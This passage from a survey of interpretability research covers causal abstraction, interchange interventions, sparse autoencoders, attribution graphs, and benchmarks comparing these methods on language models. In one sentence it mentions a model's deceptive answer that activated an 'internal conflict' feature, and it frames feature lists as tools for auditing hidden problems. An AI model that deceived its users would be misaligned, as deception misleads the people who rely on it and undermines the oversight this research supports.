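| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | about 0.50 | 0.85 or higher |
| Both boundaries | Whether it is above the lower price; whether it is below the upper price | about 0.50 | 0.85 or higher |
| Midpoint | The midpoint between the two prices | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
| Bracket | The two prices as one interval | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

The first two algorithms are compatible, since one is the other with a variable left out. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the boundaries, and reported that the match held under changes to the inputs and instructions. The low scores of the other two algorithms are important evidence because, if the rotation's 16.8 million adjustable numbers were enough to produce a match, all four algorithms should have scored well. But a low score can also mean that the search failed. Some scores were also higher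 than Alpaca's own accuracy, which Wu and colleagues attribute to swaps that put the model in a better state. So a learned swap can improve a model's answers as well as show how it reaches them.

### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues (2024) objected that swapping a subspace can change a network's output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. For example, suppose a network takes a single number $x$ as input and has three hidden units, which hold $x$, 0 and $x$. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Normally the output comes entirely from the third unit, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always 0.

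With base $x=0$ and source $x=1$, swapping along the direction that weights the first two units equally changes the units from (0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0), and the output becomes 1. We would expect this output if the direction stored $x$, and the swap works equally well for any other pair of inputs. It succeeds because it adds part of the first unit's difference between the two runs to the second unit, which does affect the output. IIA is perfect, although the direction does not involve the third unit.

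According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues (2024) reply that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. The three-unit network supports the second point. Someone who only wants to control the output can use this direction reliably, but the network does not normally compute its answer this way. IIA alone does not reveal this, but checking the range of each unit would in this case, because the second unit takes the value ½ only after a swap.

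### Why unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require alignment maps to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if every invertible map is allowed, the test becomes empty. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be put in a list, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
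3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network give that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm: each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the same task matches the network perfectly. Each layer has an invertible map under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The theorem also covers interventions that copy values from runs with earlier interventions.

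The proof builds the maps layer by layer. Because the inputs are countable, only countably many activation patterns can occur in a layer. Each new coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give every pattern its own value in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, and therefore the input and the value of any variable in any algorithm. We can call one coordinate "$a=b$" and another "$c=d$".

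A swap then combines coordinates from different patterns. No undisturbed run produces such a mixture, so the map can send it back to any unused activations. The mixture determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give that output, and the proof has the map send the mixture there. There are enough such activations for each mixture to have its own, so the map stays invertible.

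So the map itself carries out the algorithm. The network only needs to have a distinct activation pattern for each input and be able to produce every output.

The second assumption excludes some networks, including the equality network in the previous section, whose first hidden layer holds the same values for $a=b=0$ as for $a=b=1$. No map can recover $a$ from that layer, so an algorithm that stores $a$ there cannot match the network. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, satisfy this assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random real numbers.

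### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran DAS with reversible neural networks instead of rotations as alignment maps. On small networks trained for the equality task, the IIA of linear maps dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were easiest to find earlier. With the non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was above 80% even for networks whose weights were still random.

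Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm was known. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each be a comparison between two inputs. The formulas $(A\wedge B)\vee(B\wedge C)$ and $B\wedge(A\vee C)$ always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Some networks were trained to store the steps of the first formula in their second layer, and others to store the steps of the second formula there. With linear maps, the formula a network was trained on scored about 100% in that layer, while the other scored about 75% in the first group of networks and 65% in the second group. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both groups.

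They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, all with random weights. The 31M and 70M models cannot do this task even after full training. Non-linear maps still matched the algorithm to these trained models, though less well than to the untrained versions.

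The 410M model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear hypothesis intuitively attractive, but that they cannot formalize the intuition. Even linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's accuracy.

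Untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not explain these results. In a run without swaps, applying an invertible map and then its inverse leaves the activations unchanged, so the map cannot correct the model's mistakes. But IIA is measured on runs with swapped activations, where the map itself can supply the answer.

Researchers had met a similar problem with probes, because a complex enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network stores. They proposed penalising complexity and testing how much a probe could memorise, but never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues call the new version the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, but if non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

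### Prediction as a limit on the maps

Philosophers had already debated whether computation is trivial in this way. On an early view, a physical system runs a program if its states can be paired with the program's states so that each step matches. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this condition is too easy to satisfy, because the series of physical states a rock passes through can be paired one by one with the steps of any program. David Chalmers replied that a separate part of the system must realise each component of the program's state, and that the causal relations between those parts must match the program's. Constructive abstraction has a similar requirement. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because it applies even when the parts and their causal relations have to match.

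They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some invertible map can match to it, because the map gives someone complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. We see only a small sample of what a system does and usually want to predict how it will handle new cases or change with further training, so a good explanation has to help with those predictions. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If the child does this by working out the relation within each pair and then comparing the two relations, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A map that works only for the inputs used to build it gives us no reason to expect the algorithm to predict what the network does with new inputs.

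The evidence that unrestricted maps are hard to learn is mixed. Geiger and colleagues say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required interventions even with reversible networks. This is mainly true of one algorithm, which stores the first object in the equality task. IIA for this algorithm stayed near 50%, although a map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those swaps. Most of the other algorithms matched almost perfectly on new test inputs, so their maps had not simply memorised the training examples.

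A harder test did separate trained from untrained models. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they found no map that worked for the untrained 410M model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear one fairly well. This supports Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on generalisation, but it does not show which maps to allow, since both kinds passed in the trained model. It also does not show that new kinds of input would expose a wrong algorithm in a trained network. The experiment with the two formulas, in which the wrong formula passed, did not test this because its test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs.

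Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks, and do not insist on linear maps. But they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that these variables helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. In the price task, for example, the amounts might be in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

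## Testing hypotheses or listing features

All the experiments described so far began with a proposed algorithm. Other researchers first collect many features, which are directions in a layer's activation space that may each stand for a concept, and then work out what each feature means and does. This approach, called feature enumeration, needs no prior hypothesis about the task. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

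### How a sparse autoencoder builds its list

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active entries in a long list. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into the list $z$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z=\sigma(xW_{\mathrm{enc}}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x = zW_{\mathrm{dec}}+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets every entry below a threshold to 0. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

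$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Since $z$ is much longer than $x$, an SAE trained without the second term could just copy $x$, and we would learn nothing about $x$.

Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. These directions form the SAE's dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used SAEs with about 131,000 features on two layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Only about ten features were active at a time. The dictionary has far more entries than the layer has neurons because, according to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts slightly overlapping directions. If few concepts matter for any one piece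 of text, a sparse list of features may be able to separate them.

Training does not name the features, so another language model usually reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. Researchers then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active in new text. To find out what the feature does, they change its entry in $z$, decode the altered list, and add back the original reconstruction error $x-\hat x$ so that the SAE's inaccuracy does not affect the result.

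The dictionary is not a definitive inventory of what a network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists known failures, including features that are never active, duplicates, and single concepts split across several features. SAEs with different random starting points can also learn different features from the same data.

### Linking features into a graph

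A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, connect the features that are active on a single prompt:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, using only a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks.
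2. Run the model on a prompt, and replace its blocks of neurons with the transcoder's features. Add correction terms for whatever the features miss, and keep the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, as they were in the original run.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum of earlier contributions.
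4. Remove the features and links that have little influence on the output. Group similar features, and name the groups.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group, and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the calculated links describe the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

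This is very close to an interchange intervention on a variable that records the state. A researcher using causal abstraction could have proposed that variable in advance and measured its IIA over many pairs of cities. Here the researchers got the variable from the graph and confirmed it with a few interventions on particular prompts.

### Two arguments that do not meet

The main argument for enumeration is that nobody can test a hypothesis they have not thought of. Templeton and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, after training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. A probe needs a new labelled dataset for every concept, whereas an SAE takes a lot of compute to train, but only once, and then supplies millions of features, some of which will be associations the researchers did not expect. In one example of a deceptive answer, the active features included one for internal conflict,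 which Templeton and colleagues might not have thought to look for. They expected this advantage to be especially important for safety, since someone checking a model for hidden problems may not know what form a problem will take.

Some causal abstraction researchers acknowledge this limitation. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, point out that people can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they know how to add. Nobody understands protein folding well enough to list the algorithms a network might use to predict it.

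The opposing argument is that a feature can be active at the right times and easy to name without being the variable the network uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating three kinds of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that a particular case would have turned out differently after a change. An SAE's training and the descriptions of its features support only claims of the first kind. Suppose a feature is active whenever a model refuses a request. The feature may cause the refusals, or an earlier layer may detect harmful requests and separately produce both the refusal and the feature's activity. In the second case, "refusal" would accurately describe when the feature is active, but changing the feature would not affect refusals. Joshi and colleagues add that automatic descriptions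 can score well even on random structure.

The earlier swap experiments showed that probes have the same weakness, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of probes without known labels. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare a successful probe to an instrument that recovers a word from the ripples left by block letters thrown into a pond, even though the pond does not represent the word.

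The objection is weaker against attribution graphs, because the researchers who make them also intervene on the model. Joshi and colleagues reply that interventions have limits too. If changing a feature makes a model refuse, this shows an effect on the prompts tested. It does not establish that the feature is the model's mechanism for refusing, or that changing it would work against new attempts to get around the refusal. The same caution applies to DAS.

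One side has mostly argued about where hypotheses come from and the other about what confirms them, so both can be right. Templeton and colleagues compared SAEs with probes, not with tests of a stated algorithm. Joshi and colleagues do not deny that SAEs find structure, but ask when that structure is causally meaningful.

### Locating a known variable

Benchmarks compare the two approaches on a narrower task, where researchers already know which variable they want to find. In *RAVEL* (2024), Huang and colleagues tested five families of methods, including SAEs, on Llama2-7B. Each method had to isolate one attribute of an entity, so that a swap could change, for example, the country the model associates with a city without changing the language. A version of DAS trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others did best.

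*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark. One of its tasks is two-digit addition, where the proposed variable records whether to carry a 1. With base 17 + 25 and source 30 + 47, swapping in the source's carry should change the base's answer from 42 to 32. Another task uses multiple-choice science questions. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. To separate the two variables, some source questions use different letters as well as a different position. Suppose the base labels its options A to D, and the source labels them P to S with the right answer second. Swapping in the source's position should then produce B, while swapping in its letter should produce Q.

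DAS learned new directions for each variable. The other methods started from existing coordinates: raw neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or the features of public SAEs. For each set of coordinates, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose the ones that gave the highest IIA. The table gives the average IIA across layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

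| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) |
| Answer position | Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) |
| Answer letter | Gemma-2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) |
| Answer letter | Llama-3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Carry | Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) |
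| Carry | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best and that SAE features are no better than neurons. DAS has the highest average in all six rows except the carry in Gemma-2. For the answer letter, its best layer also scores slightly lower than the best layer for neurons. That difference matters little, because in some layers even swapping the entire activation vector worked, so the choice of coordinates there was unimportant.

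The carry scores are low for every method. Llama-3.1 got 96% of the additions right, and the benchmark leaves out the ones it got wrong, so poor arithmetic cannot be the reason. Either the model does not store the carry as a separate variable, or none of the methods found it.

DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it learns its directions from swaps of the same variable that the benchmark scores, whereas the SAEs were complete before anyone chose the task. The mask gives SAEs some of the same help, but it can only choose among directions already in the dictionary. Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer, since neither was designed for the task and both had a trained mask. Neurons had the higher average in every row, though by only one point for the carry in Gemma-2. This is stronger evidence against SAEs than their loss to DAS, at least for the dictionaries and variables tested.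 But the benchmark supplies the variables, so its results can't show how useful SAEs are for suggesting new ones.

Geiger helped develop both DAS and the benchmark, but anyone can submit a rival method to the benchmark's public leaderboard, and later entries have already changed the ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that used non-linear functions during training. However, a more powerful map can raise the score without explaining the model better, as Sutter and colleagues showed with non-linear maps.

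### Steering with features

A second benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), tests whether a method can steer a model by pushing its answers towards a chosen concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues found that SAEs steered worse than simple alternatives, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than changing activations. SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts in text.

In the steering test, a model receives an ordinary instruction while the method being tested steers it towards a concept such as baseball. A language model then gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero, as when the steering is so strong that the model ignores the instruction and writes only about baseball.

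Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels caused much of the SAEs' failure. They labeled features with the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of with descriptions written by a language model. They measured how often each feature was active in each post, matched features to tags, and kept the 50 best pairs for each site. On several sites, steering with these features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, but prompting still did better.

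This is a partial recovery. The LoRA score came from the benchmark's original concepts, while the SAEs were tested on their 50 best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength of the push separately for each feature, whereas the original test used one strength for all. Prompting improved with the new labels too, which suggests the concepts were easier.

Their selection procedure included a measure of each feature's effect on the output. When they removed this measure and chose features only by how well each matched a tag, steering became only modestly worse. So for these well-matched features, being active at the right times was a fairly good guide to having the right effect, which enumeration requires. This result does not show that the model normally uses the features in this way, since steering can push activations to values that no input produces.

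### A common language for both approaches

Geiger and colleagues argue that the two approaches are parts of one theory. They describe many interpretability methods, including activation patching, circuit analysis, SAEs and steering, as special cases of causal abstraction.

Geiger and colleagues treat an SAE as an attempt at an alignment map. If it rebuilt every activation perfectly, its encoder and decoder would translate between neurons and features without losing information, and researchers could then match features to the variables of an algorithm. Real SAEs always leave some error, so in this account they are approximate transformations.

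Even when an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, its features cannot always be set independently as the variables of a causal model can. With more features than neurons, some combinations of feature values correspond to no activation. For example, an SAE that encodes a single activation $x$ as $f_1=\max(0,x)$ and $f_2=\max(0,-x)$, and decodes it as $f_1-f_2$, reconstructs every $x$ exactly. At $x=3$ the features are 3 and 0. If we set $f_2$ to 1, the decoder returns $3-1=2$, and encoding 2 gives the features 2 and 0. The intervention has lowered $f_1$ and left $f_2$ at 0.

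For circuit analysis, Geiger and colleagues use a high-level model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether every connection outside the circuit is disabled. The network matches this model if the behaviour persists when the switch is on. This is a causal abstraction, but it establishes only that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, not what steps the circuit carries out.

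Steering fits the framework if the map $\omega$ translates pushes instead of swaps. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis based on steering can find ways to control a network without uncovering how it reasons. Some activations have the same value for every input, so swapping them between inputs changes nothing, but pushing them to a new value might change the output a great deal.

The methods are therefore unified at the level of definitions. This clarifies which high-level model each method tests, and thus how much a positive result establishes, but it does not make the methods equally informative or supply the algorithm that a circuit or a set of features carries out. The worked examples in this part of the theory are also small, consisting of an equality network and the bubble sort algorithm.

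### Learning the algorithm from the network

Saulus and colleagues try to remove the need to propose an algorithm while keeping the theory's guarantees. They assume that the many variables of a detailed system affect each other only through a few hidden factors, each of which summarises some variables and influences others. From recorded values, their method learns which variables each factor summarises, which it influences, and the rules that connect them.

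If a system has this form, the factors make up their own causal model, and Saulus and colleagues prove that this model is a uniform transformation of the detailed one. To make the set of factors unique, they require each factor to have at least one variable that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor affects. Other variables may belong to several factors, an overlap that is common in neural networks but that constructive abstraction forbids.

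The researchers first tested the method on artificial systems of 16 to 128 variables with 3 to 8 known factors. Where theory predicted that the factors could be recovered up to a change of scale, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. In one group of these tests, the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, compared with 0.64 to 0.70 for random mixtures of the true factors. The method therefore usually found something close to the individual factors.

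The test on neural networks was much smaller. Saulus and colleagues trained five networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. They set their method to find three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, although irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. The networks may use some other strategy that works only for numbers in this range.

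The researchers had to choose the number of factors in advance, and they interpreted the results by comparing them with concepts they had thought of themselves. Someone would still have to name a factor that matched none of these concepts. In the divisibility networks, the researchers measured only correlations, and they left future work to test whether changing a discovered factor changes a network's answers.
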